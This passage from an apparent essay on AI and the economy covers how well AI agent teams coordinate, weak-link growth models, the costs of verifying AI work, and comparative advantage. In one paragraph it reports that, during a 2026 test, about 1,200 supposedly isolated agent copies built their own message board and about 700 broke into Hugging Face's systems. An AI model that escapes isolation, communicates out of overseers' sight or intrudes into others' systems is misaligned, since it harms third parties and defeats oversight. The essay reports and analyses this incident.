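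The supercompetent AI has a skill of 12 at both tasks, while the best human at either has 9. In this two-task economy, it therefore outperforms experts at every task, which is the starting point of the inference from tasks to the whole. AI firms still have about seven copies, because coordination hasn't changed, but each copy now produces 35.2 units, compared with 13.8 for a specialist in a balanced human team. Since a copy costs 1, the specialist's work is worth about 13.8/35.2, or 0.39, which is what she earns. That is less than a tenth of her former pay but more than her outside option, so she keeps working, much as people do in Restrepo's model. The coordinators move into AI firms, where they are valuable because they help seven very productive copies work better together, and they end up earning more than the specialists.

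So every specialist stays employed despite being worse than the AI at both tasks. But this result depends heavily on the price of a copy. If that price halved and the outside option stayed at 0.25, both specialists and coordinators would be worth less than 0.25 to any employer. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing costs fall fourfold each year, and at that rate the price would halve in six months.

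The supercompetent AI would also produce far more than people do, even though it coordinates no better than the average person. Poor coordination limits the size of an AI firm but not the number of firms, so more seven-copy firms can serve the large market as it grows. This weakens the division-of-labour objection to the claim that the AI would outproduce humanity. The objection is strongest for products that need thousands of specialists in one organisation, such as an airliner. The example includes no such product, since a firm of any size can make and document software.

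In the supercooperative case, the AI's skills go back to 1.69 and only its coordination improves. Output per copy grows without limit as the firm grows, and one giant AI firm takes over the large market. Imas and colleagues note that regulation, limited capacity and competition between AI providers would probably prevent this in practice. The specialists survive in the niche market, where demand is too small for a giant firm to benefit fully from its size. An AI with the average person's skills and exceptional coordination reduces their pay to 0.41, almost the same as under the supercompetent AI, which beats them at both coding and writing.

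The ASI has both advantages. All twelve specialists still have jobs, but they earn 0.27, hardly more than they would by staying at home, so a small further improvement could push them out. Imas and colleagues say they describe only what happens around the threshold of ASI and don't consider human employment if the system improves further. They also stress that all four outcomes are scenarios that follow from their assumptions, not forecasts, so the ASI row isn't evidence that people will keep their jobs.

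In a variant of the example, Imas and colleagues raise the outside option to 1, the same as the cost of a copy. They give the AI a skill of 4 at both tasks and gradually improve its coordination from 0.80. All twelve specialists work until the AI's coordination reaches about 0.85. At that point, a copy in an AI firm of eleven produces as much as a specialist in a human firm of six, and human firms can no longer pay anyone enough to stay. Specialist employment drops from twelve to zero at once. The AI replaces the specialists because it can work in larger firms, even though it codes and writes less than half as well as they do and its competence is below the 5 of a mixed human team.

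The change can also be gradual, as when a mixed firm in the niche market replaces its specialists while the AI's skill rises from 3 to about 3.3 and its coordination stays fixed at 0.96.

In this model, task superiority is neither sufficient nor necessary for displacement. The supercompetent AI beats everyone at both coding and writing but displaces nobody. An AI of skill 4 displaces all the specialists, even though they beat it at their own tasks. But the two cases have different outside options. With an outside option of 1, the supercompetent AI would also displace every specialist, since their work would be worth only 0.39. The AI of skill 4 is also a much better all-rounder than any of the people, whose individual competence is at most 1.8.

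### How far a diverse team can get

Mosaic intelligence is a strong reply to the claim that a system better than the average person would surpass humanity. In the example, the average person has a competence of 1.69, while a balanced team of equally unimpressive individuals has a competence of 5. A test that compares the system with people one at a time does not measure the team's higher competence.

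Pooling skills is a much weaker reply to "better than every expert". Whatever mix of people a firm employs, its average skill at coding or writing can't exceed that of its best coder or writer, so no human team can be as competent as an AI with a skill above 9 at both tasks. The example is arguably unfair to the humans, because it counts the coders' poor writing against the firm, and sensible managers would not ask coders to write. Imas and colleagues connect their model to a second version in which firms assign workers to the tasks they do best. Under that rule, a balanced team of specialists would produce exactly as much per head as an AI with a skill of 9 at both tasks. Pooling skills can't take a team any further, because the best human expert is already on every task, and the inference starts from the premise that the AI outperforms that expert.

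Diversity can also help when everyone works on the same task. Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) simulated problem solvers that looked for the highest number on a ring, each with its own way of searching. Teams picked at random tended to do better than teams of the best individual searchers, because the best searchers were alike and got stuck in the same places. Copies of one AI model are about as alike as team members can be, so they may well share blind spots that a mixed group of people would not.

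That is a good reason to expect the thousandth copy to add less than the first, but it doesn't show that a diverse human team would outperform the copies. Hong and Page drew both their diverse teams and their teams of top performers from the same population, in which nobody was vastly better than the rest. If one searcher always found the highest number, diversity would add nothing. Operators could also make a team of AIs more diverse by giving copies different instructions or combining models from several companies.

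What human organisations could still do better than the copies is coordinate, and researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems do this.

### How well AI agents work together

The experiments use "agents", language models that carry out a task in many steps, often with tools such as a web browser. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published an early large study of how teams of agents fail. They collected 1,642 records of work from seven software frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), and sorted the failures into 14 types. Some came from the system's design, such as an unclear division of roles. Others came from agents misunderstanding or contradicting each other, or not checking the finished work. Imas and colleagues report that the systems failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, depending on the workflow.

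Failure rates like these don't measure how much teamwork was to blame, since a single agent might have failed at many of the same tasks. The models of early 2025 were also much weaker than today's. But Cemri and colleagues argued that better models alone would not fix every type of failure. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes them as saying that even organisations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically if their structure is flawed.

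In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared teams of AI agents with single agents. They ran 260 configurations on six benchmarks, which covered web browsing, financial analysis, game planning, workplace tasks, software engineering and work at a computer terminal. Each configuration used a single agent or one of four kinds of team, with models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Each team had the same tools, instructions and computing budget as the single agent it was compared with.

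The results varied by task. On financial analysis, which divides neatly into parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On planning, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. When agents worked independently without any check on their results, errors grew by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a coordinator checked the results first. Adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent got more than about 45% of a benchmark right.

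That last finding suggests that the better the individual, the less a team adds. However, I would treat the 45% as a rough guide, since Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in scores. The fixed budget also makes the test harsh on teams, because ten agents had to share one agent's allowance, while a firm of ten people has ten brains.

In his September 2026 essay "Swarm scaling", the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how output rises with the number of agents when the budget grows with the team. By Imas and colleagues' account, output rises as the number of agents to a power of between 0.48 and 0.68, so a hundred agents would produce between 9 and 23 times as much as one. In Imas and colleagues' own model, AI firms can grow without limit in the long run only if that power is above 1, and these agents are well short of it. Adding agents also brought only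 about half the gain of letting a single agent think for longer.

Imas and colleagues point out that the estimate probably understates what a team is worth, because it ignores the time a team saves. Ord adds in a comment that the usual measurements stop before a single agent fills its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Beyond that point the agent has to compress its earlier thinking, and adding agents may become competitive with having one agent think for longer.

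Newer work supports both qualifications. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work in organisations. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others as specialists. They communicate through a message board, and training rewards all of them for their joint result under a deadline. On a benchmark of International Mathematical Olympiad-level proofs, a single copy scored 23.8%. An organisation scored 43.7% with up to two hires, 45.2% with up to four and 39.0% with up to eight, so an intermediate size did best, as Becker and Murphy would have expected. On a benchmark of professional work, scores rose from 21.4% to 37.0% with eight hires. The coding benchmarks generally showed no such gain, and on one the largest organisation did clearly worse than a single copy.

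Zarov and colleagues then let a single copy produce as many tokens (pieces of text) as the eight-hire organisation. On the benchmarks where the organisation had improved scores, the single copy achieved about four-fifths of the gain. Their scores on the Olympiad proofs were nearly identical, 38.8% against 39.0%, but the single copy took 132 minutes per problem and the organisation took 48. The organisation's benefit was therefore mostly speed. That is still a large benefit, since a firm that finishes a year's research in four months can get ahead of its competitors.

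Coordination took up 12% of the agents' working time when the chief executive had one specialist and 30% with eight. This share grew more slowly than it would have if every agent had talked to every other agent, partly because the model learned to create hierarchies. In software projects, the share of hires with a title such as lead engineer rose from about 1% to 11% during training.

The same set-up lowered the scores of two other models on 12 of 16 benchmarks each, and one of those models shared a base model with the trained one. Coordination therefore looks like a skill AI can learn separately from the task at hand, although Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that the other models may simply have struggled with unfamiliar software.

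*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) gives an example of AI organisations outperforming a more capable AI individual. It compared copies of a fairly small model working separately with copies grouped into teams whose members communicated, using up to 100 copies. Adding separate copies soon helped little, since 20 already achieved 60% to 94% of the gain from about 100. Teams kept improving for longer as copies were added, and medium-sized teams did better than one team of 100. At equal cost, teams of ten small models overtook GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI. This doesn't show that coordination can replace skill in general, because the small model was cheap enough to run many more copies for the same money, but price also matters when comparing people with AI.

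*Danus* (2026) reports that simply adding agents to a system for mathematical research failed because they all edited one document and got in each other's way. A network of separately checked facts replaced the document, so that a single agent could work on each fact. In one run, seven agents established 3,157 facts in five days, of which 664 supported the final theorem. The gain came from a better way to divide the work, as it did in Smith's workshop. But when a proof needed an idea that no single agent could come up with, extra agents repeated the same work without making progress.

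The largest teams of AI agents so far are at OpenAI. According to Zarov and colleagues, the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, had around 10,000 agents working at once. Yet Imas and colleagues report that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to single agents that can work for longer. He also says that agents trained together easily end up working separately.

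None of these experiments gave the same tasks and budget to a human team. The coordination scores for people in the model of coders and writers are also assumptions. The evidence shows that AI agents lose a good deal of effectiveness when they work together, but people do too, and nobody has measured which loses more.

### Whether copies escape human limits

A defender of premise 5 can reply that even if agents coordinate badly today, copies can share memory in a way that has no exact equivalent in human organisations, as *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) points out. Imas and colleagues, whose model centres on the limits of coordination, make a similar case. They add that people have limited attention and care about their own careers, whereas copies can pursue a common goal.

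These advantages are real, but copies with the same skills can still know different things. Two copies that have spent a week on different parts of a project have read different files and tried different ideas, so their knowledge is dispersed much as Hayek described. A copy can send its whole record to another, but reading it uses up the other's context window. Ord gives the example of ten agents that each think for 900,000 tokens, close to the million that GPT-5.6 Sol can handle. They can't follow each other's thinking in full and have to rely on summaries, as people do. Bigger context windows and better shared memory would ease the problem, though each copy would also have more thinking to share.

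Training AI agents for teamwork doesn't guarantee that they will pursue a common goal. Zarov and colleagues tested their model with a stag hunt, a game in which each player chooses between a risky joint project and a small, safe reward. The project pays best if enough players join, in this case six out of eight. All the players ran on the same model, whose training had rewarded teamwork. Early in training 98% of choices were for the joint project, but by the end only 56% were. The agents' reasoning cited the risk that others might not join, and didn't become more openly selfish. Each agent that took the safe reward increased that risk for the others.

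Copies can also coordinate effectively on a mistake. In July 2026, during a test of OpenAI's agents, about 1,200 copies that were supposed to be isolated from each other set up their own message board and exchanged some 70,000 messages. Imas and colleagues describe how the copies came to share false beliefs about how the test would score them. None of the copies corrected the error, and about 700 acted on it by breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

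## Why the tasks left over can limit the whole

Copies that cooperate perfectly still can't finish a job if it includes a part that none of them can do. This can't happen under premise 2 of the five-premise argument, which is that the list of tasks is complete. But a list of scientific, engineering and mathematical tasks is far from complete, and economists have studied how much a few missing tasks can limit all the others.

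### Products that fail at a single point

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because its O-rings, the rubber seals between sections of a booster rocket, failed. Nearly everything else on board worked. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used the name for a theory about products that need many tasks, any of which a worker may get wrong. In the simplest version, a product is worthless unless every task succeeds, so a firm's expected output is

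V × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where V is output when nothing goes wrong and each q is one worker's chance of doing her task properly. If ten workers each succeed 95% of the time, about 60% of the products are good. A machine that did nine of the ten tasks perfectly would raise this to 95%, but no further improvement in those nine tasks could raise it any more. Hiring extra people for the tenth task wouldn't help either. As the encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory* explains, the theory assumes that several low-skill workers can't replace one high-skill worker.

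The machine also makes the tenth worker more valuable. When she worked with human colleagues, raising her success rate by one percentage point added only 0.63 good products per hundred, because their mistakes spoiled many of the products she got right. With the machine, the same improvement adds a full one. The economist David Autor, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), argues more generally that automation usually complements the tasks it can't replace.

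Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that people can spend the time they save on the tasks they keep. Suppose a worker divides eight hours equally among four tasks, and the quality of each task equals the hours she gives it. The quality of the product is then 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine takes over one task at a quality of 1.5, she has two hours and 40 minutes for each of the others, and the quality of the product rises to about 28. Her employer gains from using the machine even though it does the task worse than she did.

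Gans and Goldfarb conclude that automating one task changes the benefit of automating the next, so comparing people with machines one task at a time is not enough. Workers' incomes can rise under partial automation, and indices that add up a job's exposure to AI task by task will overstate how many people lose their jobs. But both findings depend on some tasks remaining for people to concentrate on.

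### How much some tasks can add

Kremer's theory is about quality. For quantities, the limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, as it did for ideas and experiments in AI research. This is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. It is zero for left and right shoes, which people use in a fixed ratio whatever they cost, and very high for two brands of petrol. If the elasticity between tasks is below 1, every task is essential, and a fixed amount of any one task limits total output, even with unlimited amounts of all the others. Jones and Tonetti (2026) call such tasks "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

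The arithmetic is easiest when the elasticity is exactly ½, because total output is then a weighted harmonic mean of the work done on each task. In a harmonic mean, 1/Y is a sum with one term for each task, and each term's share of the sum equals that task's share of spending. If tasks with a share s of spending become A times as productive, their part of the sum shrinks from s to s/A. The other tasks' part stays at 1 − s as long as the amount of work on them doesn't change. Output therefore rises by a factor of

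1/(s/A + 1 − s).

If all tasks cost the same, s is also the share of tasks that improve.

| Share of tasks that improve | 10 times as productive | 100 times as productive | Unlimited productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no ceiling |

When only a tenth of tasks improve, output can rise by at most about 11%, and a system a million times better than people at those tasks adds little more than one ten times better. When 90% of tasks become a hundred times as productive, output rises about ninefold. Most of the gain comes late, which is why Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects growth to accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, gives another reason for a delay. People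 often get better at one task by doing related ones, so a firm may let them keep some tasks that a machine could do.

The same formula applies to work done in sequence if s is a share of the time. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot that took over cable soldering in a factory making electric motors and increased the output of that stage by 81% to 99%. But the stage had taken only about a tenth of the 53 minutes that each motor needed, so the estimated gain for the whole process was about 5%.

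If science, engineering and mathematics accounted for a tenth of spending, a system superior only in those tasks would be in the top row of the table. Research alone probably accounts for less, since little of the spending on labour goes to it. Superiority at these tasks would therefore add little to total output directly. However, the formula assumes that the other tasks stay as productive as before, and a superior researcher might invent ways to improve or automate them. The 11% ceiling covers the system's own work and excludes any gains from what other people or machines later do with its inventions.

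In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol pointed out that playing a string quartet still takes four musicians as long as it did when the piece was written. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would take other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. If people still want both concerts and goods, a growing share of spending goes to the activities that improve slowly, and the economy's growth rate falls towards theirs.

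The formula produces the same effect. If tasks that take 90% of spending become a hundred times as productive, their share falls to about 8%. The remaining 92% goes to tasks that haven't improved, so a second hundredfold improvement in the first group would raise output by only 9%. Computers seem to have followed this pattern. Jones and Tonetti report that a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet computers' share of income in American private business has fallen from about 4.3% in the late 1990s to 3.0%.

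The table also leaves out the possibility that people change jobs. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth, treats this as an important influence on how much the remaining tasks limit output. Suppose people did all the work at first, and those replaced by machines moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there. Each ceiling in the table would then be squared, so the 11% gain would become 23% and the tenfold gain would become hundredfold. If retraining took years, output would stay closer to the lower figures in the meantime.

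### Physical work, trials and permissions

Jones and Tonetti list work that people will probably keep doing for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Much of this work is physical. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as long calculations, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking around a cluttered room. One explanation is that evolution improved human movement and vision over millions of years but never selected for the ability to solve equations.

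Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds this difference to Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI. In his numerical example, half the value of output comes from cognitive work and half from physical work, and a machine needs ten million times as much computing to replace an hour of physical work as an hour of cognitive work. The world's computing grows by 22% a year. Machines can do all the cognitive work after about 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92 years. Between those two points, people earn about half of all income.

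These dates depend on very rough numbers. If computing doubled every year instead, the wait for physical work would be about 27 years. Bara acknowledges that if computing keeps growing, machines will eventually be able to do any task that requires a finite amount of computing. Workers keep a share of income permanently only if machines can never do some essential physical task, or if computing stops growing before they can. Moravec's observation supports a long delay, but it doesn't show that machines can never do such a task.

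Trials and permissions could also hold up progress. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, told the podcaster Yascha Mounk that AI could invent any number of cancer drugs but each would still have to go through years of clinical trials and regulatory approval. Mounk gave the example of builders, who know how to build houses but often can't because of zoning laws and objections from neighbours.

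Some of the waiting is biological, as Amodei acknowledges. If a drug took ten years to develop and discovery took four of those years, instant discovery would still leave six. Hospitals could run more trials at once, though, so the number of new drugs each year might rise much more than the time per drug would suggest. Zoning is different because a city could abolish its rules without any new technology, or keep them however good the technology gets.

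### Checking the results

The motor factory still needed a person to inspect the robot's work. In 324 operations, the operator found and repaired two badly inserted cables, which took 94 seconds. Checking was easy because a trained person could see the faults at once. Checking a long-term business plan or a million lines of unfamiliar code would be much harder.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that verification will become the scarce human contribution as AI makes it cheap to carry out tasks. By verification they mean finding out whether a result is what people intended, and taking responsibility for it. Their model compares two costs for each task. The cost of automating it falls as computing and knowledge grow. The cost of checking it is

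w × t/S,

where w is an expert's pay, t is the time until a mistake would show up, and S is the expert's experience. A programmer learns about some errors within milliseconds, while an investor in a new company may have to wait years. More experience helps an expert to spot problems sooner, but if her pay rises faster than her experience, checking becomes more expensive.

In Catalini and colleagues' model, a firm can use AI productively on a task only if the AI is cheaper than a person and somebody can afford to check its work. If agents do the equivalent of a million hours of work and people can check 2% of it, only 20,000 hours count as useful output. But firms may use the other 98% anyway, because they save money immediately and much of the harm from later mistakes falls on other people. The researchers call this use of unchecked work a "Trojan Horse". They think the need for checking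 explains why the first popular AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which users can check in seconds.

Catalini and colleagues do not expect people's hold on this advantage to be secure. They describe three human roles as "each powerful, each precarious": checking and underwriting AI's work, settling conflicts between values, and acting where no good data exist. AI is taking over the routine work through which juniors become experts, and experts who correct AI systems produce the data that trains their replacements. The paper concludes that keeping a human in the loop is "a transient state" that gets shorter with each generation of models.

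AI could check AI's work, but Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker built in the same way may have the same blind spots, so its approval would give false confidence. For a system that outperforms every expert, this is the most important part of their argument. If the list of tasks includes checking, the system is better at it than people are, so people's skill can't be the reason to keep them involved. But an outside check is also valuable because it is independent. Investors wouldn't let an accountant audit her own accounts, even if she were better at arithmetic than any auditor.

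Catalini and colleagues' formal model supports a weaker conclusion than their text suggests. They write that even if AI automated 99% of execution, the 1% left for human oversight would hold back explosive growth. But their production function has an elasticity of substitution of 1 between measurable work and human judgment, so a fixed amount of judgment does not cap output. The limit comes from the share of AI work that people can check, and output can keep growing if AI work expands faster than that share falls. They also reclassify a check as ordinary execution once a machine can measure the result, as when software tests new code, so the remaining verification is human partly by definition.

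### How long the remaining tasks hold back growth

Growth models also account for the time it takes to automate the remaining tasks. In an influential model that Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published in 2019, machines take over more tasks over time, at a pace set outside the model. According to Jones and Tonetti, bottlenecks in this model can restrain growth while some tasks still need people, but growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

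Jones and Tonetti apply a similar model to American history and let new ideas speed up automation. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had used machines only for the tasks already automated in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in private-sector productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) between then and 2023 would not have happened. Better machines doing the same tasks would soon have run into the limits in the table. Most growth came from giving machines new tasks.

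This result relies on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call heroic. They asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each period, and its answers implied that machines did 33% of private-sector tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation had proceeded at half that rate, the estimated lead for machines would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to as little as 0.1. The long-run forecasts use the same measurements, and they warn that the draft's numbers may change.

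Jones and Tonetti model two futures. In the slower one, machines everywhere improve at the historical pace of the private sector. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is just 13% above its previous trend. In the faster one, machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite by about 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which they are assumed to improve. But in the slower future, that limit makes no visible difference for 75 years, so steady growth over the next few decades would not show that some tasks are impossible to automate.

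Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies about growth to weak links. People who accept that weak links matter can still disagree about how quickly machines will overcome them. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because it expects earlier automation.

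The elasticity matters at least as much. If some tasks become unlimitedly productive and the amount of work on the others stays the same, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where s is again their share of spending and σ is the elasticity. The next table applies this to software, which Jones and Tonetti put at about 2% of American output, to all cognitive labour, which they put at a third, and to a hypothetical 90%.

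| Tasks with unlimited productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2%) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive labour (33%) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% of all tasks | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

The elasticity makes little difference for software, but for 90% of tasks it determines whether output roughly triples or rises a thousandfold. At an elasticity of 1, output has no ceiling in any row.

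Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. They cite a review of many studies that found an average elasticity of 0.3 between labour and capital, and recent estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks should be lower still, because firms can replace labour with capital by automating tasks as well as by changing how much of each task they do. This is reasonable evidence that the elasticity is below 1, but it all comes from economies in which people still did much of the work. Consumers can also avoid some bottlenecks by buying something else. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* combines weak links within production with a high elasticity between final goods, so a shortage that ruins one product need not limit the whole economy.

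Jones and Tonetti also give an approximate measure of how strongly automation and new ideas reinforce each other:

Φ ≈ (0.5 + x/(1 − σ))/3,

where x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that firms automate each year at the start. It applies when the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, even with a constant population. With an elasticity of 0.3, the private sector's 1.7% a year gives a value of about 1, and the computer industry's 4% gives about 2. Raising the elasticity to 0.5 would increase the private sector's value to 1.3. A full recalculation would have to adjust the model's other parameters too, but even this rough version shows how close the slower forecast is to an explosive one.

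### If no task is left over

The objection from weak links applies only while machines leave some essential task undone. In the formula for output, the ceiling disappears when s reaches 1, and in Jones and Tonetti's model full automation leads to explosive growth. The objection therefore counts against premise 2, that the list of tasks is complete, but doesn't show that superiority on a complete list would be insufficient.

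If the list of tasks is complete, complementarity even strengthens the inference from outperforming experts at every task to dominating the whole. Suppose a product needs a hundred tasks, and people do each one correctly 95% of the time and machines 99% of the time. In the simplest version of Kremer's model, people get the whole product right 0.6% of the time and machines 37% of the time, or about sixty times as often.

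If the list of tasks is incomplete, a system may do most of the work without dominating production. If machines did 90% of tasks a hundred times as productively but couldn't do the other 10% at all, they would produce nothing without people, because every task is essential. People without the machines would still produce what they do today. But the weak links don't limit harm in the same way. Jones points out that damaging a single link can do great harm, so an AI system that was superhuman only at software engineering could help somebody attack the financial system.

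Machines also do not have to outperform people at the remaining tasks to replace them. In a model by Demirer and colleagues that fits existing patterns of AI use, a firm may give AI a step that a person does better. Suppose that, in the harmonic version of the economy, machines did 90% of tasks a hundred times as productively as people do now, but did only a tenth as much work on each of the other tasks as is done today. They would produce about as much as humanity does today with no people at all. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, they would produce about a quarter as much.

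## Comparative advantage: why the better producer still trades, and on what terms

If machines could do every task better than people, people might still have useful work. David Ricardo gave the reason in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). In his example, Portugal needs less labour than England to make either wine or cloth, yet both countries gain if Portugal makes wine and buys English cloth. Several economists have applied the argument to trade between people and AI. Their critics mostly accept Ricardo's theorem but doubt that people would earn much from the trade.

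### Ricardo's argument in numbers

Suppose an AI can produce 100 units of research or 20 units of care in an hour, and a person can produce 1 unit of research or 2 of care. The AI has the absolute advantage in both. But the AI gives up 5 units of research for each unit of care it produces, while the person gives up only half a unit. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in care.

Suppose each works for ten hours in a community that needs 20 units of care. If the AI provides the care, it finishes in an hour and produces 900 units of research in the other nine. The person adds 10, for a total of 910. If the person provides the care, it takes her all ten hours, but the AI can spend all ten on research and produce 1,000 units. The community therefore gets the same amount of care and 90 more units of research when the person provides the care, even though she is worse at it than the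 AI.

The size of the AI's lead doesn't affect this result. If the AI became a thousand times better at both tasks, it would still give up 5 units of research for each unit of care, because 100,000/20,000 is the same as 100/20. The economist Josh Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, makes the same point with an example in which Adam can grow either 8 carrots or 2 bananas. When a new technology makes Adam ten times as productive at both, he still gives up 4 carrots for each banana, so he should go on buying bananas from Betty, who gives up only 2. The theorem requires the two producers' ratios to differ. If an AI were exactly 50 times better at both tasks, nobody would gain from specialising, although the person's hour would still add something to the total.

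Both sides gain if a unit of care trades for between half a unit and 5 units of research. At a price of 2, the person earns 4 units of research an hour by providing care, instead of the 1 she could produce herself, and the AI's owner gives up 2 units of research for each unit of care instead of 5. Ricardo's argument doesn't determine where in this range the price will settle, or whether even the top of the range is enough to live on.

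### The most an employer would pay

At the top price of 5, an hour of care earns the person 10 units of research, a tenth of what the AI makes in an hour. No employer would pay her more than a tenth of the cost of an AI-hour, because that is all her hour replaces. If an AI-hour costs $1, her wage can't exceed $0.10. If computing is so scarce that an AI-hour costs $500, the limit is $50, even though she is no better at her job.

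Hendrickson gives the general condition. Let w be the hourly wage, c the price of a unit of computing, and L(j) and A(j) the amounts of task j that an hour of labour and a unit of computing complete. Employing a person is cheaper when

w/L(j) < c/A(j),

which rearranges to w < c × L(j)/A(j). A worker who can choose her task will choose the one at which she is least far behind, so her wage limit is c times the highest value of L(j)/A(j). In the example, this ratio is 1/100 for research and 1/10 for care. If AI became ten times as productive at everything, the limit would fall tenfold unless c rose. But c may well rise, since computing that does more is worth more.

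Whether ten cents an hour leaves a person destitute depends on what she has to buy. Suppose an AI-hour costs $1 and AI does some of both kinds of work. Competition then brings the price of research down to 1 cent a unit and the price of care to 5 cents, so her ten cents buys 10 units of research or 2 of care. If an AI-hour costs $500, research costs $5 a unit and care $25, and she earns $50 an hour, which buys the same amounts.

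Cheap AI therefore makes her poorer in anything whose price doesn't fall along with the price of AI, such as land, and food and heating to the extent that they depend on land and energy. It doesn't make her poorer in things that AI can make from computing alone. The dispute over human wages is about how scarce AI will be compared with land, energy and other things that computing alone can't produce.

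### How scarce AI will be

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may become better than people at every task but still thinks most people could have well-paid jobs. In his example, a certain amount of computing can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. If the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, together they produce $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, they produce $1,000 plus whatever the doctor can earn in another job, which Smith assumes is much less than $200.

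Readers objected that computing would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replied that abundant AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more from AI, so the value of AI's best uses keeps rising. He is right that AI has an opportunity cost as long as people must choose between uses for it. But in his example, the doctor gets the work only while the computing has another use worth more than $800 plus whatever the doctor could earn in another job. Once engineers have all the AI they want at that price, the next unit of computing goes to medicine.

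When Smith reposted the article in 2026, he clarified that he had called plentiful, high-paying jobs possible, not certain, and that they depend on limits to AI that do not also apply to people. His two examples are a shortage of computing and legal restrictions on the land and energy that data centres may use. He says both amount to some restriction on data centres, and he now presents the article as an argument for restricting them by law. The claim is therefore much more modest than the title suggests, since those jobs may require legislation as well as comparative advantage.

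He also thinks that chips may stay scarce even without any laws. Under Rock's Law, an old rule of thumb, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little over the same period, so something specific to chips must be making them hard to produce. But although new factories have cost more, they have also produced far more computing, and the cost of each computation has fallen throughout.

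An Econlib article on AI and comparative advantage notes that transistors can become only about 140 times denser before they reach the width of an atom. That limits how much computing fits on a chip, but manufacturers could still make more chips. The article argues more persuasively that as computing gets cheaper, people find so many new uses for it that total demand rises faster than the price falls.

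In Hendrickson's argument, prices keep people in work. Suppose a carer asks for $20 an hour and an AI-hour costs $100. A unit of care then costs $10 from her and $5 from the AI, so everyone chooses the AI. But the extra demand makes AI-hours more expensive, and carers without work accept less. When an AI-hour costs $150 and a carer asks for $15, a unit of care costs $7.50 from either, and at any lower wage the carer is cheaper. Firms can't avoid the higher price by starting more AI agents, because each new agent adds to the demand for computing. Hendrickson also expects a richer society to invent new tasks, and falling relative wages to encourage tasks that use a lot of labour.

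This shows that some wage exists at which people find work, but the price of computing won't necessarily stay high. When an AI-hour is expensive, firms have a reason to build more data centres. Over the long run, competition should bring the price down towards the cost of building and running another one, and if that cost keeps falling, most of the adjustment has to come through lower wages. Hendrickson himself acknowledges this danger, remarking that comparative advantage is little to rely on if everyone is living at subsistence.

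### When handing over the work costs more than it saves

A reply to Smith, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, points out that using a less productive worker takes more than paying her wage. Somebody has to find her, agree a price and explain the job, and an AI might finish many jobs before the explanation was over. In the example of research and care, an hour of the person's work saves the AI a tenth of an hour, or six minutes. If the AI has to spend six minutes instructing her and checking her work, hiring her saves nothing. If the AI were a thousand times as productive as she is, an hour of her work would save it only 3.6 seconds, so instructing and checking would have to take less than that.

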